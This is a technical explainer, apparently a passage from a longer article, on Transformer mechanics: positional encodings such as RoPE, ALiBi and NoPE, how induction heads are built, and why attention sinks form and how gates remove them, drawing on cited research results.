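| Learned vectors | 1 in principle, 5 in GPT-2 small | A vector for every position, plus helper heads in GPT-2 small |
| ALiBi | 2 | An earlier layer that makes repeated tokens distinguishable |
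| NoPE | 2 | The same, with a signal that fades along the text |

### Why count costs if a deep network can do without?

A sceptic could say that one extra layer matters little in a network with dozens of them. If a deep enough Transformer can compute nearly anything, RoPE adds little to what it can compute.

But the same argument would make almost every component look useless, because a network with enough layers can work around the absence of most of them. Whether a network can represent some function therefore rarely distinguishes one design from another. A better measure of a component is whether it lets the network compute a function with fewer heads and neurons, compute it in earlier layers, and learn it more easily. If a head can work only after earlier layers have recovered position, fewer layers remain to build on its output, and the heads and neurons that recover position can't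 easily do other work.

How easily an encoding supports one head doesn't determine how well the whole model performs. In Haviv and colleagues' experiments, ALiBi beats sine-wave vectors at every size, although sine waves allow a previous-token head in the first layer and ALiBi doesn't. Schröder and colleagues trained models of 148 million parameters and got nearly identical validation losses, 2.846 with ALiBi and 2.842 with RoPE. A model needs to do many things besides attend sharply to the previous token, and ALiBi makes some of them easy, such as attending broadly to recent text.

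Some NoPE models even outperform models with explicit encodings. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition, and tested them on longer examples. NoPE had the best average rank. But most tasks used lengths of up to 20 in training and 40 in testing, and counting predecessors is easiest at short lengths. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes the NoPE models' ability to handle longer examples as extremely weak, though slightly better than that of models with explicit encodings. Nearly all the models were also close to perfect at the training lengths, so the experiment couldn't show how much harder NoPE had made the tasks to learn.

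The comparison is clearer in larger language models, where NoPE performed worse than RoPE. When Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.86 with NoPE and 4.46 with RoPE. On the FlanV2 instruction data, it was 6.64 with NoPE and 6.44 with RoPE. The DroPE paper also reports a higher loss for NoPE than for RoPE throughout training.

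They explain this by how slowly positional heads develop. For any pattern, such as attention to the previous token, they define a positional bias that measures how far a head's attention favours it:

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text, and the weights $c_{ij}$ are positive where the pattern has attention and negative elsewhere. $A^c$ is zero when attention is uniform. The gradient of $A^c$ with respect to the head's weights limits how fast training can create the pattern.

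At the start of training, token embeddings are small random vectors, so they differ little in absolute terms. One can prove that if these differences are at most some small $\varepsilon$, then the positional bias and its gradients are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer of a NoPE model. Heads begin by averaging almost evenly, and averages of similar vectors are also similar, so later layers don't make the vectors much more different. A RoPE head, by contrast, has a positional preference from the first step.

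The bound may be loose in practice because transformers normally rescale each vector before it enters a head, which can turn small absolute differences into large ones. The measured gradients are more convincing. At initialisation, the gradients towards diagonal and previous-token patterns were far smaller in NoPE than in RoPE models, and the gap widened in deeper layers. These measurements cover only the start of training, so we can't tell from them how long the delay lasts.

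The researchers then tested whether a model still needs RoPE once it has learned. They trained three models with about half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens each. One used RoPE throughout, one used NoPE throughout, and the third used RoPE for the first 14,000 steps and no positional encoding for the last 2,000. The third model matched the RoPE model's final perplexity and did better than the NoPE model.

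The second and third models end up with the same architecture after the same number of training steps, so a NoPE network can represent a better solution than ordinary NoPE training found in that many steps. By Proposition 5.2, any previous-token head in the first layer must stop working reliably when RoPE is removed. In the final 2,000 steps, the model therefore has to learn to do the same computation in a later layer or compensate in some other way. This is evidently much easier than learning everything without RoPE.

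The experiment doesn't prove that positional heads were the bottleneck. After 14,000 training steps, a network has also learned good embeddings and MLP weights, which would help after almost any change to its attention. The gradient measurements make the researchers' explanation plausible, but a direct test would have to track individual heads through the change.

Larger models also recover from losing RoPE. The researchers removed it from SmolLM, an open model with 360 million parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, and continued training at the original context length. The model regained over 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens. After 120 billion tokens it surpassed the original, but that much additional training might have improved it even with RoPE.

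Removing RoPE also helps on long texts, where its slow pairs reach angles that didn't occur in training. In the experiment with half-billion-parameter models, each model had to retrieve one of several facts hidden in texts twice as long as those in training. The plain RoPE model's success rate was 0%, which rose to 19% with the best of three methods for slowing its rotation. The model that had always used NoPE reached 36%, and the one that had dropped RoPE reached 42%.

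## How are induction heads put together, and how does the architecture change the design?

In "I saw the dog chase the", "dog" followed the earlier "the". An induction head at the second "the" attends to "dog" and raises the probability that "dog" comes next. The next word in the full sentence is "cat", so the head is wrong here. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of error in the opening of a Harry Potter book. After induction heads formed, the model was better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two cases of "Mrs Dursley".

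"Dog" is the right target only because of the token before it. A logit compares one token's query with one other token's key, so no head can select "dog" on that basis if its key contains nothing about its neighbours. Another head must first either store each token's predecessor or find the earlier "the" and pass on its position.

### Storing the predecessor

In the standard design, a previous-token head in an early layer copies each token's predecessor into its residual stream. Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$ and $e(t_j)$ its embedding. If we ignore everything else in the stream, the result is

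$$x_j = e(t_j) + B\,e(t_{j-1}),$$

where $B$ is the previous-token head's $W_O W_V$. This matrix moves the predecessor's embedding into directions of its own, so later heads can read the two parts separately. The stream of "dog", at position 4, now contains both "dog" and "preceded by *the*".

The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query and value from the token itself and its key from the stored predecessor:

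$$q_i = W_Q\, e(t_i), \qquad k_j = W_K B\, e(t_{j-1}), \qquad v_j = W_V\, e(t_j).$$

If $W_K B$ is close to $W_Q$, a token produces nearly the same vector whether it is the query or the stored predecessor in a key. The logit is then highest at positions $j$ where $t_{j-1} = t_i$. The second "the", at position 6, therefore attends most to position 4, and the head copies "dog" from there. The match has to work at any distance, so in a model with RoPE, the dimension pairs that rotate slowly suit it best.

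Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output goes into another head's keys. Their larger models sometimes have a more elaborate version. Some two-layer models also develop a head that attends a bit further back, which the researchers presume lets induction heads match more than one preceding token.

The causal mask prevents the first "the" from attending to later tokens, so the model has to store the link between "the" and "dog" at "dog". Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* that the model therefore has to store the previous token's identity at every position in case a later position uses it, even if that information doesn't help to predict the next token.

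### Copying a position instead

The alternative, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, needs position vectors in the residual stream, so that $x_j = e(t_j) + p_j$. An early head at the second "the" attends to the first one and copies its position vector, $p_3$. A later head turns $p_3$ into $p_4$ and attends to the token at position 4.

With sine-wave position vectors, a single rotation matrix $S$ gives $S p_j = p_{j+1}$ for every $j$. If the later head's $W_Q$ applies $S$ to the copied vector and its $W_K$ reads each token's own position, then

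$$a_{6j} = (S p_3) \cdot p_j = p_4 \cdot p_j,$$

which is highest at $j = 4$. Here the early head affects the later head's query, not its keys. The table compares the two designs on the example.

| Design and head | Query | Matching key | Value copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored predecessor: early head at "dog" | One place before position 4 | Position 3 | "the" |
| Stored predecessor: later head at the second "the" | "the" | "the", stored at "dog" | "dog" |
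| Pointer: early head at the second "the" | "the" | "the" at position 3 | Position 3 |
| Pointer: later head at the second "the" | One place after position 3 | Position 4 | "dog" |

Both circuits use two heads in two layers and make the same prediction, but they have different weaknesses. The early head in the pointer design has to avoid attending to its own token, which matches the query just as well as the earlier copy does. The stored-predecessor design rarely has this problem, because the key of the second "the" contains "chase".

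Repeated matches also cause more trouble for a pointer than for stored predecessors. If "the" has occurred twice before and the early head divides its attention equally between the two copies, it writes the average of two position vectors. Even if the vectors for different positions are nearly orthogonal, each successor then gets only half the attention logit that a single match would give it. With stored predecessors, both successors keep the full logit and share the attention.

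In return, a pointer may need only a few dimensions to store a position, whereas a stored predecessor needs enough to distinguish it from tens of thousands of other tokens. But the position has to be exact, because an error of one place makes the head copy the wrong token.

RoPE doesn't supply such positions directly, because it doesn't change the values. In the first layer, a head that attends to position 3 gets the content "the" but not its position. ALiBi and the T5 bias have the same limitation.

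A RoPE model could recover positions from the causal mask, as NoPE models do. One layer would write each token's position into the residual stream, the next would copy the position of the matching token, and a third would attend to the token after it. The pointer circuit would therefore need at least three layers, compared with two for the standard circuit.

### Which design do trained models use?

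The two papers that made induction heads well known provide evidence only for stored predecessors. Elhage and colleagues add sine-wave position vectors just before $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so position information never enters the residual stream or the values. They note that this rules out pointer arithmetic in their models, and they mention the pointer design only as a possibility for other architectures.

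Their evidence for the standard design comes partly from the weights. They multiplied the matrices along the path from a token, through the previous-token head, to the induction head's keys. If the circuit matches identical tokens, the product should give each token a high score with itself. They measured this tendency by the share of positive eigenvalues, and used the same measure for copying. All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored extremely high on both. They aren't sure that eigenvalues are the best summary, but they also showed that the heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics can't help.

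A later correction to the paper reported that a bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers, some with billions of parameters. They describe the same two-head circuit, but define an induction head by its behaviour because weights are much harder to analyse in large models. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and make that token more likely. A pointer circuit would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show which design a large model uses. However, Elhage and colleagues report that K-composition with a previous-token head is the basic building block in large models too.

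A better test is to give a network readable positions and see what it learns. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, did this with a task that chains several induction steps. The input mixes pairs such as A B, B C and C D with pairs from other chains, and the network has to get from A to D. Each token's vector has a position vector attached, so pointers are available from the start. Even so, in three 12-layer networks with one head per layer, the first useful head linked the two members of each pair, which let later heads find the second member by the first. After that, the three circuits differed considerably. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but the results show that training doesn't necessarily lead to pointer arithmetic when positions are readable.

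GPT-2 small contains parts for either design, since it has heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token and a sharp previous-token head. But it doesn't seem to rely much on exact pointers taken from its learned position vectors. Letting ten neighbouring tokens share one position vector should make such a pointer land on the wrong token, yet it hardly changes the model's output. Later layers could still take pointers from the position signal that the causal mask provides.

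### Can a single layer do it?

Both designs need two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer has to be very large to do the same job. At every position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. (*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several variants, which call for slightly different constructions.) If a one-layer Transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can do this for texts of length $n$, then

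$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to $n$. Three different symbols are enough to make the task this hard. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about $\log n$ bits.

The proof uses the Transformer as a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to communicate. Alice has a list of $k$ answers, each 0 or 1, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They write a text that lists Alice's answers, with a marker from Bob before each one. Every marker is 0 except the one before the answer Bob wants, which is a question mark. The text ends with another question mark, so the model has to output Bob's answer to continue it correctly.

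In a single layer, the logit of an answer token depends on that token, its position and the final question mark, but not on the marker before it. Alice can therefore calculate the combined contribution of her tokens to each head without knowing Bob's choice. She sends him their average value and total weight, which takes about $mp$ bits per head. Bob adds the contribution of his markers, completes the softmax and reads off his answer. Since the same message works for any choice Bob makes, it must contain all $k$ answers, which takes at least $k$ bits.

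The theorem makes few assumptions about the rest of the network. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, so it covers RoPE as well as learned position vectors. The computation after attention is unrestricted, so even an enormous MLP wouldn't help. But the proof does require that a token's key and value don't depend on its neighbours.

For actual models, however, the bound is loose. If we count only the 64 dimensions of each head, GPT-2 small's 12 heads with 16-bit numbers give $hmp = 12{,}288$, twelve times its context of 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model of that width. In practice, training fails at sizes well within what the theorem allows. Xu and colleagues trained models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. One-layer models with 1,024 dimensions had great difficulty learning induction,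 while two-layer models learned it perfectly.

### Shifting the keys

The standard circuit needs its first layer only to move information by one token. If the architecture does this itself, one layer should be enough. Olsson and colleagues tested the idea with "smeared keys", in which each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$\hat{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s = 0$, the key at "dog" is the key of the preceding token, "the", but the value still comes from "dog". A head that matches identical tokens therefore becomes an induction head.

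Their test also bears on when induction heads form. They measured in-context learning as a model's loss at the 50th token minus its loss at the 500th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads appeared. One-layer models showed neither the rise nor the heads. With smeared keys, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier, so part of the usual delay seems to come from learning the shift.

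Positional encoding might affect the timing for the same reason. NoPE models are slower than RoPE models to start learning previous-token attention, so we expect their induction heads to form later. But Olsson and colleagues changed the keys, not the positional encoding, so this remains a prediction.

Muşat's experiments show another influence on timing. In a 24-layer network, an induction head appeared abruptly after about 450 passes through the training data. Heads for the later steps of the chain formed afterward and reused it. This sequence occurred only when the training target included the intermediate steps. A separate set of 64 networks, with one to eight layers, had to output only the end of a three-step chain, and all of them failed.

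Xu and colleagues extended smeared keys to the values. In their KV-shifting attention,

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}.$$

The four trainable numbers can differ for each set of keys and values, and they can become negative. An induction head needs $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$.

The paper proves that one such head, in one layer of width $d$, can implement an idealised induction head exactly. The ordinary construction used for comparison is only approximate. It uses two layers, and their width is $2d$ because each token has to carry its predecessor's content as well as its own. The paper acknowledges that both results are constructions and that a better one might exist for the ordinary architecture, so the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary Transformers need twice the width.

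In experiments on random sequences, a one-layer model with KV shifting learned induction much faster than an ordinary two-layer model, and giving the ordinary model four layers didn't speed it up. With only 8 dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model learned very poorly, while the one-layer model with KV shifting did much better with half as many parameters. KV shifting made no difference on a control task that required memorising which token follows each of about 200 pairs, so its advantage is not just a general improvement in learning.

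The effect on language models is smaller. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks was 38.6% with KV shifting and 36.5% without. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8% and 38.1%. Several of the individual benchmark scores are close to chance; both 19-billion-parameter models got less than 50% on Winogrande, which offers two choices. The training losses are better evidence, because KV shifting had the lower loss in all five pairs of runs with 1.5 billion parameters.

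It is less clear that the language models improved because of induction. Xu and colleagues checked whether each of the 128 sets of keys and values in the 2.9-billion-parameter model depended more on the current or the previous token:

| | Key mostly current | Key mostly previous |
|---|---|---|
| **Value mostly current** | 50 | 17 |
| **Value mostly previous** | 9 | 52 |

Only 17 sets have the arrangement that an induction head needs. Random starting values would put about 32 sets in each cell, so training moved many heads away from this arrangement. A model may need only a few induction heads, so 17 could be plenty. But most of the sets use the shift in other ways, which may account for part of the gain.

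### Short convolutions

A short convolution also moves information between neighbours, but it has separate weights for every coordinate and reaches further back. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of nearby tokens' vectors to each token. The usual version covers the current token and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r},$$

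where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A model can apply this at four points in each layer: before attention, to the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and inside it. When applied to queries, keys and values, a Canon layer includes KV shifting as a special case, because it can shift the key coordinates and leave the value coordinates alone. By the same argument as before, one attention layer is then enough for an induction head.

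Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, uses induction to illustrate what Canon layers do. A Canon layer copies the first token of a pair into the stream of the second, so attention only has to find the match. The layer can therefore replace an early previous-token head, but this explains little of its benefit. In small synthetic tests, Canon layers in the first block alone recovered a small fraction of the gain in multi-step reasoning, and most of the gain came from later blocks.

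Canon layers also reduce the need for RoPE. In those tests, models with Canon layers worked better with RoPE on a quarter of each head's dimensions than with full RoPE or none. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the convolutions handle much of the local processing, such as locating nearby tokens, for which attention otherwise relies on RoPE.

A Llama-style model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored 62.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with Canon layers and 60.6% without them. The Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The layers add 0.07% to the parameters and, in an optimised implementation, 2 to 3% to the time per training step. Across four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. But the comparison can't isolate the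 effect of the convolution, because the Canon models also had RoPE on only a quarter of their dimensions.

Two much larger open models have since adopted short convolutions, according to Allen-Zhu. Inkling (975 billion parameters) applies them to keys and values, and Marin (535 billion) applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of attention and the MLP.

A convolution can replace the previous-token head, but not the search that follows. Allen-Zhu gave models several sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]" and then repeated the beginning of one, which an induction head could complete. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, the Transformers got at least 99.5% right. Linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size, got between 72% and 98% right, even though they all have short convolutions.

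Chaining two such steps was much harder for every model. When the text gave one person's birth year and said that another person was born in the same year, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers answered about half of the questions correctly, while guessing would get a third right. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, most of their advantage over guessing disappeared, with or without Canon layers.

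## How do softmax and the first token let a head do nothing?

An induction head has nothing to copy when the current token hasn't occurred before. But softmax weights always add up to one, so the head still has to attend to something, and it adds whatever it reads there to the residual stream. Most trained models get around this by attending to the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. It takes up a large share of all attention. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% goes to the BOS marker, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

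### A default that adds almost nothing

Suppose an induction head attends from "cat" in "I saw the dog chase the cat", with BOS in front. "Cat" hasn't appeared earlier, so all seven words get a logit of 0, while BOS gets 8. The words' value vectors have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, and BOS's value vector has length 0.1. The table compares this case with a head that can't attend to BOS, and with a head that finds a match and gives it a logit of 14.

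| Case | Attention to BOS | Attention to words | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match, BOS unavailable | – | 100% | 3.8 |
| No match, BOS available | 99.8% | 0.2% | at most 0.12 |
| One word matches | 0.2% | 99.8% | about 10 |

For a head to do nothing by default, BOS must have both a high logit and a short value vector. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B meets both conditions. In the example studied, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

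The BOS token needs a higher logit in longer texts to keep the same share of attention. If BOS had a logit of 8 and 1,000 words each had a logit of 0, the words would together receive about a quarter of the attention.

### What marks the first token

The causal mask lets every later token attend to the first token. It also makes the first token easy to recognise, because that token can attend only to itself. Its vector in every layer therefore depends only on its own embedding (and its position vector, if the model has one), whereas later tokens' vectors also contain information from earlier tokens.

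In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how attention sinks respond to unusual inputs. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received on average more than 30% of its attention. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text without BOS and 91% did on random tokens, so the first token's meaning hardly matters. When the text was a single token repeated 64 times, no heads had a sink. All the copies then have the same vector, so each looks like a first token and the attention spreads over them. In GPT-2 XL, learned position vectors make the copies differ, and 62% of heads still had sinks.

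### From a large activation to a high logit

From an early layer on, the first token's residual-stream vector in Llama 3 8B is far longer than any other token's. The extra length comes from a few coordinates with huge values, known as massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama 2 7B to the MLP in the second of its 32 layers. For each affected coordinate $k$, the MLP's output is approximately

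$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the token's rescaled vector, $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant, and the direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates. A token whose vector points along $s$ therefore gets huge values in all of them at once. The values stay in the residual stream until the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them.

Before a layer uses a token's vector, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 1,000 while the rest are about 1. Rescaling turns the two large entries into about 45 and the others into about 0.045, and the two large entries account for 99.8% of the squared length. The layer therefore receives almost the same input for the first token of every text, and $W_K$ turns this into almost the same key. A head can create a sink just by giving its queries a shared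 component along that key. The value will be short if $W_V$ has small weights for the same few coordinates.

In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are shorter vectors than those of other tokens. They still produce high logits because the angle between them and the queries is small.

GPT-2 builds its sinks from different parts. Its queries include a learned bias vector $b$, so that $q_i = W_Q x_i + b$, and each logit contains the term $b \cdot W_K x_j$, which is the same for every reading token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is unusually large for the first token. The first layer's MLP turns that token's position vector into massive activations, mostly in the coordinates to which $b$ and $W_K$ together give the most weight. The researchers then changed one part at a time and measured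 the average attention to the first token in the later layers:

| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Remove the query biases | 25% |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 2% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56% |
| Zero the key weights for three coordinates with massive activations | 37% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56% |

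Llama has sinks in nearly all its heads, even though it has neither query biases nor position vectors in the residual stream. So, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, each part of the GPT-2 circuit is unnecessary in some other architecture. Training seems to produce the same default with whatever parts are available.

### When sinks appear in training

To find out what sinks depend on, Gu and colleagues trained many Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. In the standard version, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps, and 18% of heads had one at the end. Sinks also appeared with every positional encoding tested, and in models with no positional encoding. Models trained on too little data had no sinks.

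In larger models, the first sinks form above the lowest layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B they appeared in several middle and late layers at once, after about 2% of training.

The most informative runs changed the attention operation. One gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. Another replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero.

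| Attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key, value zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with a learned vector added to the output | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights scaled to add up to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights left as they are | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid rows differ only in whether the weights must add up to one, and removing that requirement removes the sinks. For the last row, the researchers rescaled the weights afterwards to make the count comparable. At a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without scaling reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, though its loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

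The extra key became the sink in place of the first token, and 73% of heads gave it more than 30% of their attention. When the researchers replaced its zero value with longer and longer fixed vectors, the sink moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that heads use the sink because it adds little to the output.

In some tasks, a softmax head must attend to the first token, BOS, to output nothing. Ran-Milo (2026) proves this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* for a task in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If an ordinary token gave a substantial share of its attention to another ordinary token, $W_V$ would have to map that second token to almost nothing to keep the output at zero, and its content would then be missing from the average at the trigger. A single softmax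 layer that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. Attention that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, can solve the task without attending to BOS.

### Do sinks protect against over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason why inactive heads would help a network. After many layers of averaging, the tokens' vectors may become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. Sinks slow this down, because a head that gives 99% of its attention to BOS has only 1% left for mixing in other tokens.

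They express this as a bound on how much a small change in token $i$'s initial vector can affect token $j$'s final one:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ limits how much one layer can magnify a change. Each path takes one step per layer from token to token, and each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the total attention over all heads for that step, plus a term for staying at the same token. Longer texts and more heads give a change more ways to spread. (The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although a change in a token would also alter them.)

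In Gemma 7B, the researchers changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and compared the internal vectors before and after. The change spread much further through the model when they removed BOS. But this wider spread could be one symptom of a general breakdown, because a model that relies on BOS works badly without it. In one of their own small models, trained with BOS at the start of every text, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

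Their training experiment avoids this problem. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer texts had many more, although the losses were similar. Sinks are also more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

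Both trends fit the over-mixing account. The trend with size is weaker evidence, since a larger model may have more specialised heads that are idle on most tokens. Sun and colleagues also name the length of training texts as a main influence, along with the number of dimensions per head. But they interpret sinks differently, as a way to vary how much each head contributes and to steer some heads towards short-range links within a sentence.

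A head can also be partly on. If BOS takes 60% of the attention and its value vector is near zero, the head's output shrinks to about 40% of what it would otherwise be. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use sinks and other extreme values mainly for this kind of rescaling. When they capped the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model at 1,000, its loss rose slightly, and when they capped them at 100, training failed.

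*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) rejects the softmax explanation. It attributes sinks to the massive activations, which make the first token's vector nearly identical across texts, and notes that sinks appear only in the layers after these activations. We would expect this order if massive activations help build the sink's key, but the order doesn't explain why training produces such a key.

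### Giving the head a gate

If heads attend to the first token because they can't switch themselves off, a switch should make the sinks disappear. Gated attention provides one by multiplying a head's output $y_i$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the reading token:

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_g$ is a trainable matrix. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in a layer's output, averaged over layers.

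| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per output coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| One per output coordinate, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

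The last row is the best control because its gate has as many parameters as the one in the second row and also depends on the input, but can't close. With this gate, the sink is almost as strong as in the ordinary model. The sink disappears only when the gate can switch off each head separately, depending on the reading token. A gate on the values can't do this because it depends on the token that the head reads from.

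The gate on the values removes most of the massive activations but leaves almost 30% of the attention on the first token, which also counts against the claim that massive activations cause sinks.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared training with and without a gate in models with the Pythia-410M architecture. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers of the ordinary model but stayed much lower throughout in the gated model. The gate therefore largely prevents the sink from forming.

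Together with the sigmoid experiments, these results make softmax's fixed total the best-supported cause of sinks. The model doesn't seem to need information from the first token, only a way to reduce a head's output. But the results fit both explanations for reducing it, idle heads and over-mixing, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens. Training gated models on texts of different lengths could separate the two. If over-mixing is the reason, the gates should close more often in models trained on longer texts, even for heads with relevant tokens to attend to.

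### Learned sink logits

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a simpler switch. Each head has one learned number $s$ that takes part in the softmax like the logit of an extra token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model then discards this extra token's share without scaling up the others, so the remaining weights can add up to much less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to ordinary attention with a gate:

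$$\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{e^{s} + \sum_{\ell} e^{a_{i\ell}}} = \alpha_{ij}\;\sigma\Big(\log \sum_{\ell} e^{a_{i\ell}} - s\Big).$$

This gate has no input of its own, unlike the gate of Qiu and colleagues. It opens when the ordinary logits are high enough, or when there are enough of them. With $s = 8$ and seven logits of 0, as in the "cat" example, it lets through 0.2% of the output. With 1,000 logits of 0, it lets through 25%, although the head still has no match.

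Reports differ on whether this removes the first-token sink. In the 2026 study of rescaling, Qiu and colleagues find that gpt-oss has effectively no sinks or massive activations on real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports sinks on BOS in the middle layers of gpt-oss 20B. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink absorbed most of the sink-like attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The MiniMax developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

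*Softpick* (2025) reports results that fall between these. It finds first-token sinks in 35% of heads with ordinary softmax, 16% with $s$ fixed at 0, 9% with a learned $s$, and 2% with gated attention.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that a head with a learned sink still uses the first token because the learned sink has no value vector, so the model needs BOS to add a constant vector to the output. This explanation fits poorly with the small models of Gu and colleagues, in which an extra key with a value of zero completely removed the first-token sink.

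The difference may instead be that $s$ is the same for every reading token. The logits of an extra key and of the first token both depend on the query, so a head can raise its default for some tokens and lower it for others. With a fixed $s$, the head has to shift all its ordinary logits to get the same effect. The gate that was the same for every input had a similar limitation and also left much of the sink in place.

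## How can one tell that a trained model uses a given construction?

GPT-2 and Llama 3 build their attention sinks from different parts, so a proof that certain queries and keys would produce an attention pattern doesn't show how a particular model produces it. We need to distinguish three claims: that a construction exists, that training can find it, and that a given model uses it.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Example |
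|---|---|---|
| The construction exists | A proof, or a set of hand-written weights | The proof by Barbero and colleagues for a previous-token head |
| Training can find it | A training run that ends with it, or a proof about gradient descent | The two-layer model of Cheng and colleagues |
| A given model uses it | Measurements of the model's own queries and keys, and changes to them that have the predicted effect | The angles that Jonasson measured in Phi-1 |

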